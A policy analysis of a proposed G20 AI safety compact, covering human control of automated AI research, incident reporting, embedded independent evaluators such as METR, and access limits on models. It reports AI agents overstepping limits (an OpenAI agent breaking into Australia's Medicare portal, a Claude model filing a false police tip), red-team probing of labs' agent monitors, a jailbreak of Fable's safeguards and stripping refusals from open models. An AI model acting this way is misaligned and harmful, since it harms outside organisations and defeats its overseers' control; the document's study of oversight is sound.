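The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, is looking for a better dividing line. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A configuration is easier to observe than a rate of progress, because an inspector can find out whether agents choose their own research goals, can start training a new model, or can alter the software that monitors them. The same model could then face light rules when it fixes bugs for a human team and strict rules when it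 runs a research programme.

An illustrative standard on these lines might read:

A named employee approves every training run for a new frontier model and every extension of what AI agents may do without permission. No agent can change the systems that monitor it. Staff can stop all research agents within one hour, and they prove this in a drill every three months.

An auditor could check most of this from records and by watching a drill. The standard would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since METR found the clearest signs of acceleration in those. It would deal fairly well with intervention but only partly with detection. The named employee might approve a training run based on a report written by AI agents, without being able to tell whether it was accurate, and the records would still show full compliance. The standard also wouldn't ensure that a model behaves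 as intended, which AISI says nobody yet knows how to do.

The rule would slow some companies more than others, and the delays would probably grow. A few formal approvals would change little where people still steer most of the work, but a company whose agents led most of its research would lose more time at every checkpoint. It would also have a stronger reason to resist the rule or to demand that its rivals follow it too. If automation continues at roughly the rate Anthropic reports, the rule will be harder for companies to accept in November 2027 than it is now.

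## Disclosure of risks and independent checks on developers

A company's records of who approved each training run will reassure few outsiders if only its own staff can read them. Burnham's second and third guardrails address this problem. Under the second, developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and are "open about what they know and quick to report incidents", in the words of the Prime Minister's Office. Under the third, independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks. These checks depend on disclosure, because experts can check only what a company lets them see.

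### Who learns what, and who checks it

The second guardrail mentions governments and the public in one phrase, but they need different information. A developer can tell a government in confidence that its new model has found a way into widely used banking software, but publishing the details would help criminals. Public disclosure reaches customers, rivals and outside researchers, so more people can spot a mistake, but companies leave more out of it. Incident reporting is narrower because the developer has to tell a named recipient about a particular event by a deadline.

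Checks also differ in what they examine. Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot help a beginner break into a hospital's network. An evaluation tests the model, perhaps by letting beginners use it to attack a copy of such a network. An audit compares the company's conduct with a rule, such as its own promise to run that test before every release. In independent verification, someone with no stake in the answer judges whether the company's evidence supports its claim.

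A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that the risk of the company's model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it called the report's evidence for this inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published a risk report would have found no problems.

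Burnham has not said which kind of check he means. The phrase "managing those risks" suggests an audit, but he has offered developers AISI's help with evaluations.

### Two incidents that took months to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

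The second guardrail would have required OpenAI to report the breach quickly. If the company knew in June, a three-month delay would have broken that rule, but if it noticed only in September, it could say that it had complied. The wording also doesn't specify whether to tell the American or the Australian government first.

The third guardrail might have done more to shorten the delay. Outside experts can find weaknesses in a company's monitoring within weeks, before an agent evades it. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it was up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. At Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the equivalent system and also found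 several new vulnerabilities. The flaws at OpenAI may have had nothing to do with the Medicare breach. The guardrail also says only that experts "can check", so a company could comply without anyone running such a test.

The other incident did less damage but is harder to classify. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

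The illustrative rule on incident reporting given earlier applies when an agent enters a computer system without permission. It would miss this case because the police want the public to use the site. A rule that applied only to frontier AI might miss it too, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. The second guardrail covers "incidents" without defining them, so Anthropic could have argued that one piece of spam did not count. The police could have answered that a false lead in a murder case wastes detectives' time and might send them after an innocent person.

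A broader rule could cover any unrequested action by an agent that affects an outside organisation. This would include the false tip, but also every misdirected email, and officials would soon have more reports than they could read. It would probably work better for developers to report break-ins within a day and minor incidents in a monthly summary, while promptly telling the affected organisation about every incident. The guardrail mentions only governments and the public, but a police force deciding whether to act on a tip needs the information sooner than either.

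### What existing laws require

Two American states and the European Union have laws on reporting AI incidents. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the other two already apply.

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
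| **California's SB 53**, for developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, for large frontier developers | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

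The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year would be $600 million. The American penalties are small for a company of that size, although an investigation by a state's attorney general could harm it more by damaging its reputation.

Neither the Medicare breach nor the false tip fits these laws well. Under California's law, an event is a critical safety incident mainly if it involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's final text follows California's closely. The EU's definition is wider and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An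 agent that read European patients' records might therefore trigger the duty to report, but one that read Australian patients' records probably would not.

The reports also go only to the authorities that made the rules. California's go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and Europe's go to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell another country's government that an agent has entered that government's systems. A G20 rule requiring this would be a useful addition, and it would have applied directly to the Medicare breach.

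The European rules on independent checks go further than the American ones. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to let outside evaluators assess their riskiest models, with some exceptions. California requires large developers to publish how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any. If "can check" in the third guardrail means that companies must give the experts access, the guardrail would require more of a Californian company than state law does.

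OpenAI's September proposal goes beyond common reporting protocols. *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company also wants a shared global way of classifying incidents, and common methods of tracking and responding to alignment problems, in which a model departs from its developer's intentions. The standards would cover incidents in pre-release testing as well as in the real world. AI safety institutes around the world would help set them through a centre in the US Commerce Department.

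A shared scale would make the Philadelphia case easier to handle, since the tip could get a low grade and a longer deadline. Including tests also makes sense, because an agent being tested can still reach real websites. But a developer that grades its own incidents will be tempted to choose low grades, so the compact would need to let a national institute overrule the company, or at least see the incidents it graded lowest.

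### Experts inside the laboratories

According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". His office's written version of the third guardrail leaves this out.

Anthropic already provides an example of independent checks on a developer. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now have company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and much the same internal tools as its risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), published on a Ukrainian news site, reported that Anthropic also encourages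 its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The evaluators' daily work may be similar, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to hand over documents. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Governments would learn a lot about how seriously a company takes safety from how it divides its computing power, and an examiner with legal powers could have insisted on seeing that information.

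AISI has the same weakness. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

An evaluator's independence also depends on its funding. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Salvaggio describes it as having "close ties to the industry it monitors" and calls its November report "commissioned by Anthropic". METR took no fee for the report, although "commissioned" suggests that it did.

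Job offers from AI companies may threaten METR's independence more than payment does. One member of the METR team had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. The problem will recur, because few people can evaluate frontier AI and the companies want to hire many of them. A standard could require evaluators to wait a year before joining a company they have assessed, but some good candidates would then refuse to become evaluators.

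An evaluator also needs to be free to publish. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not reveal what was removed. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories, according to EconoTimes, so it makes the final decision in a dispute.

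### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. These terms allowed much broader redactions than the categories announced in October, possibly because the work had begun in August.

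METR published its main conclusions freely, but without most of its best evidence. The missing material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

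The third guardrail, as worded, would have required nothing more of Anthropic, because independent experts saw the evidence and reached their own view, and the guardrail has no publication requirement. It is less clear whether Anthropic met the second. The company was not fully "open about what they know" in the ordinary sense of the words, and the guardrail has no exception for trade secrets. Anthropic could reply that the duty is to tell people about the risks, which METR did by publishing its conclusions.

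Byrne raised the case with Burnham on 30 November, loosely describing the redacted evidence as being about how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the laboratories would go along with the four principles. Burnham answered that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was needed. This is encouraging, but a company that wants intervention in general may still object to publishing a particular table.

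METR's access revealed information missing from Anthropic's public August report, which said that AI had not yet made the company's research twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. It described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its separate review of the August report, METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little sense of how close the company thought it was to its own limit.

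California's law offers a partial model for handling redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the safety documents that the law requires it to publish. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full text for five years. The rule did not apply to METR's report, which no law required. An illustrative standard for the compact could extend the idea to outside evaluators:

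A developer may remove a passage from an evaluator's report only if it fits a category that the developer published before the evaluation began. The evaluator lists every removal and says whether the report's conclusions depend on the removed passage. The AI institute in the developer's home country receives the full report within seven days and settles any dispute.

Anthropic's October terms already come close to the first two sentences. The third would change more, because the company would no longer make the final decision. The developer's government would also have to judge a company it may regard as a national asset.

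### The case against wider access

Companies' first objection is that disclosure gives away trade secrets. In Anthropic's case there is also a safety argument for secrecy. If rivals learned how the company had sped up its research, they could speed up too, and AISI worries about that kind of acceleration. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

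Governments can read material that is withheld from the public. Mowshowitz also backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, partly to obtain the full report. Officials could follow the example of medicines regulators and bank supervisors, which have handled commercial secrets for decades. Another option is a joint report on several companies, which can sometimes present a finding without revealing which company it came from. METR has tried this. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for one report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

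Trade secrecy is a weak excuse for reporting an incident late. OpenAI could have told the Australian government which portal its agent had entered and when, without explaining how it had trained the agent.

The security objection is more serious, because every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

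METR restricts what its own staff can learn. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Embedding evaluators in the company can further reduce the risk of leaks, since an evaluator who works in the company's office on the company's laptop has less reason to take data elsewhere. This is a good argument for Burnham's version of the third guardrail. Embedding helps less if a dozen governments each want a copy of the results, so the compact would do better to rely on one or two trusted evaluators for each company than to give all G20 members the same access.

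Dependence on the companies is harder to fix. METR says that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports in public, and Anthropic has since given it more access, which is somewhat reassuring. But outsiders cannot see the criticisms that an evaluator decided not to make. An evaluator would be in a stronger position if a government appointed it, a levy on the whole industry paid for it, and the law gave it a right of entry. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The Miami summit ends that day, so the leaders are unlikely to have time to discuss the proposal there.

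Finally, critics can say that the tests are too immature to support a standard. Evaluators use inconsistent methods, so their results are hard to compare. To repeat a test, another evaluator may need the model's weights, which companies guard closely. An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model, called a harness, and a good harness can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A company could therefore pass a test of the model alone and then sell a much more capable agent built on it. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, made several of these points at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes.

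The international network of AI institutes has begun to address the differences in method. Its July best-practice document also covers open questions, so it is more useful as guidance for evaluators than as a pass-or-fail test for companies. The compact could require evaluators to follow the agreed practices and state which harness they used, without yet setting a minimum score for every model.

Audits can start sooner because many of them require no new science. An auditor can find out when a company first learned of an incident, whether its monitoring was switched on that day, and whether it ran the safety tests it had promised. In the Medicare case, finding out when OpenAI first learned of the breach would show whether it took three months to notice the breach or to report it.

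## Beneficial use and keeping models from bad actors

The fourth guardrail is about what happens to AI in the wider world, whereas an auditor could check much of the first three from a developer's own records. The Prime Minister's Office says the public should be confident that AI is "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors".

Deciding who can use AI, so as to keep it from bad actors, is a separate matter from having companies develop it for science and medicine. Burnham put the point about access more strongly to the Liaison Committee, where he wanted developers to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", according to Byrne's transcript.

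Almost any AI company could meet the guardrail on building AI for science and medicine, because frontier models are general-purpose. A company that sold its model mainly to banks and advertisers could still point to a single hospital among its customers. Governments could make the aim more definite by paying for it, for example by funding computing time for medical researchers. Burnham's office mentioned another £500 million alongside the guardrails, but that money is for security. It is for testing frontier AI, for cyber-defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

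The two aims can conflict because the same abilities are useful to good and bad people. A scientist developing a vaccine asks many of the questions that someone building a biological weapon would ask, and a hospital's security staff look for the same weaknesses as a thief. Developers cannot see a user's motives, so they block requests that merely look risky. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. A stricter filter that Anthropic added in June also blocked more routine coding and debugging. Judging companies only on how well they keep bad actors out would encourage them to block more harmless requests, including some from scientists.

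### The evidence of misuse

Burnham gave the committee two pieces of evidence that attackers already use AI. The first was a 26 November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution but kept making payments. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was back online on 2 December, while pensions and personal independence payments were still offline, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*.

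The department has confirmed that the attack was deliberate, but the role of AI is less certain. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that Burnham changed his wording within a single answer. He began by telling the committee that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI tools, and ended by "confirming" it. Downing Street's statement that day used only the word "suggested". By 1 December, the government had not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment, and had not explained whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The department had found no evidence that the attackers took personal data, although some of the affected systems held it. Burnham has ordered an urgent investigation into the cause.

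Speed alone is weak evidence that the attackers used AI, since hackers have used ordinary automated scripts for decades. Even if investigators confirm that the attackers used AI, the guardrail's relevance depends on which model they used. The developer of a hosted model could have closed their account, but nobody could have cut off their access to an open-weight model running on their own machines.

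The second piece of evidence came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend against cyber-attacks. Burnham said it had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no numbers, so the rise could have been from an average of two reports a month to thirteen. Organisations may also have become quicker to suspect AI, especially after the NCSC issued a public warning on 24 November.

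The increase does fit with the agency's earlier statements. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. At that point experts had seen AI find many more software flaws but had not seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

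The NCSC's explanation is more useful for judging the guardrail than its figure. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Basic security measures could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. Some of the attackers' software was designed to help organisations test their own defences, so it also had a beneficial use. The NCSC traced the AI to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Developers could do more to catch resellers, who supply access to companies' hosted models without permission, but open models are a much harder problem for Burnham's guardrail.

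### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights, or trained parameters, are a file of numbers. Qwen 3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion of them, which take up about 14 gigabytes in compressed form. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran it on a laptop in November. Once people have downloaded such a file, the developer cannot delete their copies, see what they do with the model, or cut off their access by closing an account. It can forbid criminal use in the licence, but criminals will ignore that.

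Anthropic protects Fable with separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, and it can add a new filter within weeks. None of these protections come with a downloaded model. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with modest skills can usually remove the refusals by training the model a little more.

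The best open-weight models are Chinese. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported in June that they rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, then one of Anthropic's strongest models. The reasons are probably mostly commercial. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models, so they keep the weights secret. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI started from behind, and many foreign customers did not want to send their data to China. By giving the weights away, the companies won users who run the models on their own hardware. This also saves the companies computing power, which American chip export limits have made scarce in China.

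Publishing a model's weights makes the model available to everyone, including bad actors. A G20 rule against giving bad actors access to models, if read literally, would stop Moonshot from publishing its next model but let Anthropic continue much as before. It would be hard to persuade the Chinese government to accept this, because it promotes open models abroad. The rule would also have little effect at first, because the models already published would stay in circulation. If read more loosely, the rule would only require a company to refuse customers it knew to be criminals. That would hardly affect open models, because their developers mostly don't know who their users are.

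Several benefits of openness serve the guardrail's other aim. Researchers can examine and alter the inside of an open model, and others can repeat their experiments on exactly the same version. A hospital can use an open model without sending patients' records to anybody. Free models also limit how much the large American companies can charge. In a poorer country, an open model may be the only affordable one that no foreign company or government can switch off. Poorer G20 members will probably press this point, since the 2025 Johannesburg declaration emphasized development so heavily.

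The main argument for restricting the publication of AI models is that it is irreversible. Anthropic could block requests the same day it learned that a hosted model was helping people to make a nerve agent, but Alibaba could do little except warn people if a model it had published was doing so. How much this matters depends on the harm. According to Axios, American officials, allied governments and AI companies worry most about cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Organisations can fix many of the weaknesses that hackers exploit, and defenders can use open models too. But a new virus might spread for months before anyone had a vaccine, so even one dangerous release could be unacceptable.

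A compromise would be to test each model before its developer publishes the weights. Testers would remove the trained refusals, as a criminal would, and measure how much the model helped a beginner beyond what was already freely available. But if each new model were only slightly more dangerous than the last, all of them would pass. The rule would also need a fixed limit for the worst harms, and governments would have to agree on it before any model reached it. A restriction might only delay the use of open models for ordinary hacking, because the best ones are only months behind the closed models. The delay would help if organisations used it to fix the basic weaknesses the NCSC describes.

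### Eighteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the United States tried a much blunter way to control access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June to put its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had released them three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber-defence.

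According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order did nothing to keep this ability from bad actors, who could have got it from a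 Chinese model instead.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable back on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had also trained the stricter filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases.

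Other governments were mainly concerned about their own dependence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory" and called for more technological sovereignty, The Decoder reported. The order strengthened an existing plan, as the Commission had proposed measures for that purpose earlier in the month. Some European researchers wanted heavy joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

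Britain was also exposed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a complaint that until the order, British researchers had been studying the technology, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order still affected British users. Burnham was not yet prime minister. His team wanted to reduce dependence on the United States but had not defined how, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*. A day after Burnham took office, Coleman (2026) urged him in *Andy Burnham needs a ‘sovereign and safe AI’ policy* to attract more AI companies to Britain, arguing that a company that relied on the British market would be harder to turn against British users.

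The episode may also have hurt American interests. The Trump administration wants the world to adopt American AI, and Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued that the order had undermined that strategy by giving other governments a reason to build their own. The order also gave foreign users a reason to choose open-weight models.

### Who would decide which actors are good

Before the order, Anthropic itself had decided who could use Mythos. A developer can react quickly and knows more than anyone about what its model can do. But it also wants to sell the model, and foreign governments have no say in its choices. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a request from the US government, so a developer's own government may partly decide who gets access.

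A government knows more about criminals and spies than a company does, but it also considers its rivals and industries. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said his office had worked to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". A rule based on nationality is also a poor way to find bad actors. If Anthropic had been able to apply the June order exactly, it would have cut off a British cancer researcher but not an American fraudster.

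Allied governments could decide together who gets access to the most advanced models. The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for this, according to the Grenada Chronicle. The scheme would have suited Britain, a G7 member. But China, India, Brazil and South Africa are outside the group, and they would be very unlikely to sign a compact in Manchester that let seven rich countries decide whether to trust them.

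The G20 would be unable to agree on a list of bad actors, because some members would list other members. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of the AI hacking tools the NCSC described. Several G20 governments accuse each other of sponsoring such groups.

Members would find it easier to agree on bad acts. All 19 countries in the G20 have joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, so they could require developers to stop their models from helping anyone build one. Agreeing on hacking would be harder, since many of these governments have intelligence services that break into foreign computers and would want to keep doing it.

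The compact could also set conditions for cutting off foreign users. Anthropic says Lutnick's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The company wants governments to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would have scored low.

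A G20 rule could require a government to explain its decision on a scale like this, and to give foreign hospitals and other essential users some notice. Burnham's plan still included access to powerful models in September, and such a rule would be a modest way to restore it. Governments would insist on an exception for emergencies, and the government that wanted to cut off access would probably decide what counted as an emergency.

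## What the United States and China would have to accept

In September 2026 the United States and China both endorsed the Carolina Principles, and Burnham will have to make his compact compatible with them. The principles conflict less with the four guardrails than the news reports suggested. The harder problem is that the two governments distrust each other and disagree about where to settle such matters.

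### What the ministers agreed in North Carolina

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) is a four-page list of aims for research, testing and adoption. The official text never mentions AI by name. It also has no clause calling on governments to avoid creating new regulators for AI, although the White House requested one before the meeting and The Star reported that the document includes one.

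Governments aim to apply the existing rules of each sector to AI "where appropriate", so a medicines regulator would deal with AI that designs drugs. New regulation should cover only novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address. A government that wanted a new AI regulator could still argue that no existing body covers the problem.

According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that drone deliveries needed new regulation because the old aviation rules weren't designed for them. Burnham could make the same argument about AI that does AI research. A bank supervisor can examine how a bank uses a model, but no sector regulator is responsible for what agents do inside a laboratory before the model has customers.

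News reports included Russia and China among the countries that agreed, but the document comes from the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill" and lists no names. That wording may be deliberate, since Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit.

The ministers also issued a longer statement, which does discuss AI (G20, 2026). Britain endorsed it too, and has put the G20 statement on its own government website. Together the two texts compare with Burnham's guardrails as follows:

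| Guardrail | Nearest wording from North Carolina | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | New rules for novel problems that existing law cannot address | Silent, but leaves room for a rule |
| Disclosure and incident reports | Voluntary sharing of best practice; strong protection of trade secrets | Silent on incidents, and a likely dispute over disclosure |
| Independent checks | Standards based on performance and outcomes; better measurement of AI | Compatible if the checks are voluntary |
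| Good uses, and no access for bad actors | Money for research, AI in healthcare, access to "secure and trustworthy" models | Compatible on science and medicine, in tension on restricting access |

Burnham can base his case for human control on the G20's AI principles of 2019, which the ministers acknowledged. The principles ask those who develop and use AI to provide safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". Trump and Xi both attended the Osaka summit that welcomed them. The wording on human determination is vague, but Burnham could use it to present his first guardrail as an extension of something both men have already accepted.

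The preference for standards based on outcomes would affect how Britain drafts the standard. American officials could object to a rule that a named employee must approve every training run, because it prescribes a process. A one-hour limit for stopping all research agents would fit that preference much better, because it sets only a result.

The North Carolina texts conflict most clearly with the idea of a common standard. Both call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. The single set of global standards that Burnham requested at the UN would be inconsistent with these September texts, though they would leave room for four principles that each government carries out in its own way.

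### The American position

In asking the G20 to create no new AI oversight bodies, the White House is objecting to new institutions without taking a position on any particular rule. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, calls the argument "procedural rather than substantive" and thinks this makes it effective. Canada had signalled before the meeting that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety, which it could do without supporting a new agency.

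Britain could respect the American request and still get much of what it wants, because suitable bodies already exist. One is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009. Stan reports that its chair told G20 finance ministers, in the week of the North Carolina meeting, that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Another is the US Commerce Department's AI centre, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present form in 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and Curi reported that OpenAI wants to set international standards through it. The United States could therefore take part in independent checks on developers without creating a new body.

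American officials and executives also object to rules against harms that have not happened. In TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, asked governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. Kratsios said that policymakers should not treat every new technology as a first-of-its-kind problem. Huang's standard weakens the case for human control of AI research, since Burnham mainly worries about systems that do not exist yet. Incident reporting fits the standard because it covers things that have already gone wrong.

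Trump has used Burnham's favourite word, "guardrails". After meeting Xi in May, he told reporters that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Asked which ones, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." These remarks don't commit him to anything, but they would make it slightly awkward for him to object to the word.

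Since September the American position has moved in two directions. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) linked his refusal to his voluntary accord with six American technology companies. But on 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told a gala in New York that Trump had directed him to hold talks with China on very advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent expected the two countries to compare how they review models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for oversight. He also wanted each country to warn the other quickly of serious incidents.

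That agenda is close to Burnham's first three guardrails, so Washington probably objects less to the subjects than to discussing them in a forum of 21 members, where the United States has to bargain with everyone. Washington's answer may also depend on which official gives it. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, described an administration that wanted the world to follow its lead on AI while it was divided at home. Lutnick, who negotiated the Carolina Principles, might reject a compact that the Treasury could accept.

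The US government does not appear to have responded to the Manchester Compact in the days after Burnham named it. An indirect answer may come at the Miami summit, where leaders could formally adopt the Carolina Principles. That would give the principles' language on national sovereignty the backing of presidents and prime ministers less than a year before the Manchester summit. In September, G20 ministers also launched an "AI Prosperity Compact", so the G20 already has an agreement with a similar name, but it covers worker training, not safety.

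### The Chinese position

China already regulates AI more tightly than the United States does at the federal level. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, it has also had to label AI-generated content. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour. Chinese officials would therefore be familiar with reviewing models before release and with short reporting deadlines.

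But these rules serve a different purpose from Burnham's. The assessments check, among other things, that a model's answers uphold "core socialist values". The 2023 measures also exempt AI that a company develops without offering it to the public in China. They would not cover a laboratory whose agents were designing its next model in private, which is the case that worries AISI most.

Loss of control seems to concern Beijing too. A government-backed safety framework of September 2025 lists it among the risks of AI. More recently, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to export controls, and EconoTimes reports that they cited the danger of AI technology escaping control or spreading improperly. The measure would also protect Chinese companies' technology from foreign rivals, so the stated reason may not be the main one. Still, Beijing would find it hard to call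 the first guardrail absurd after giving this reason at home.

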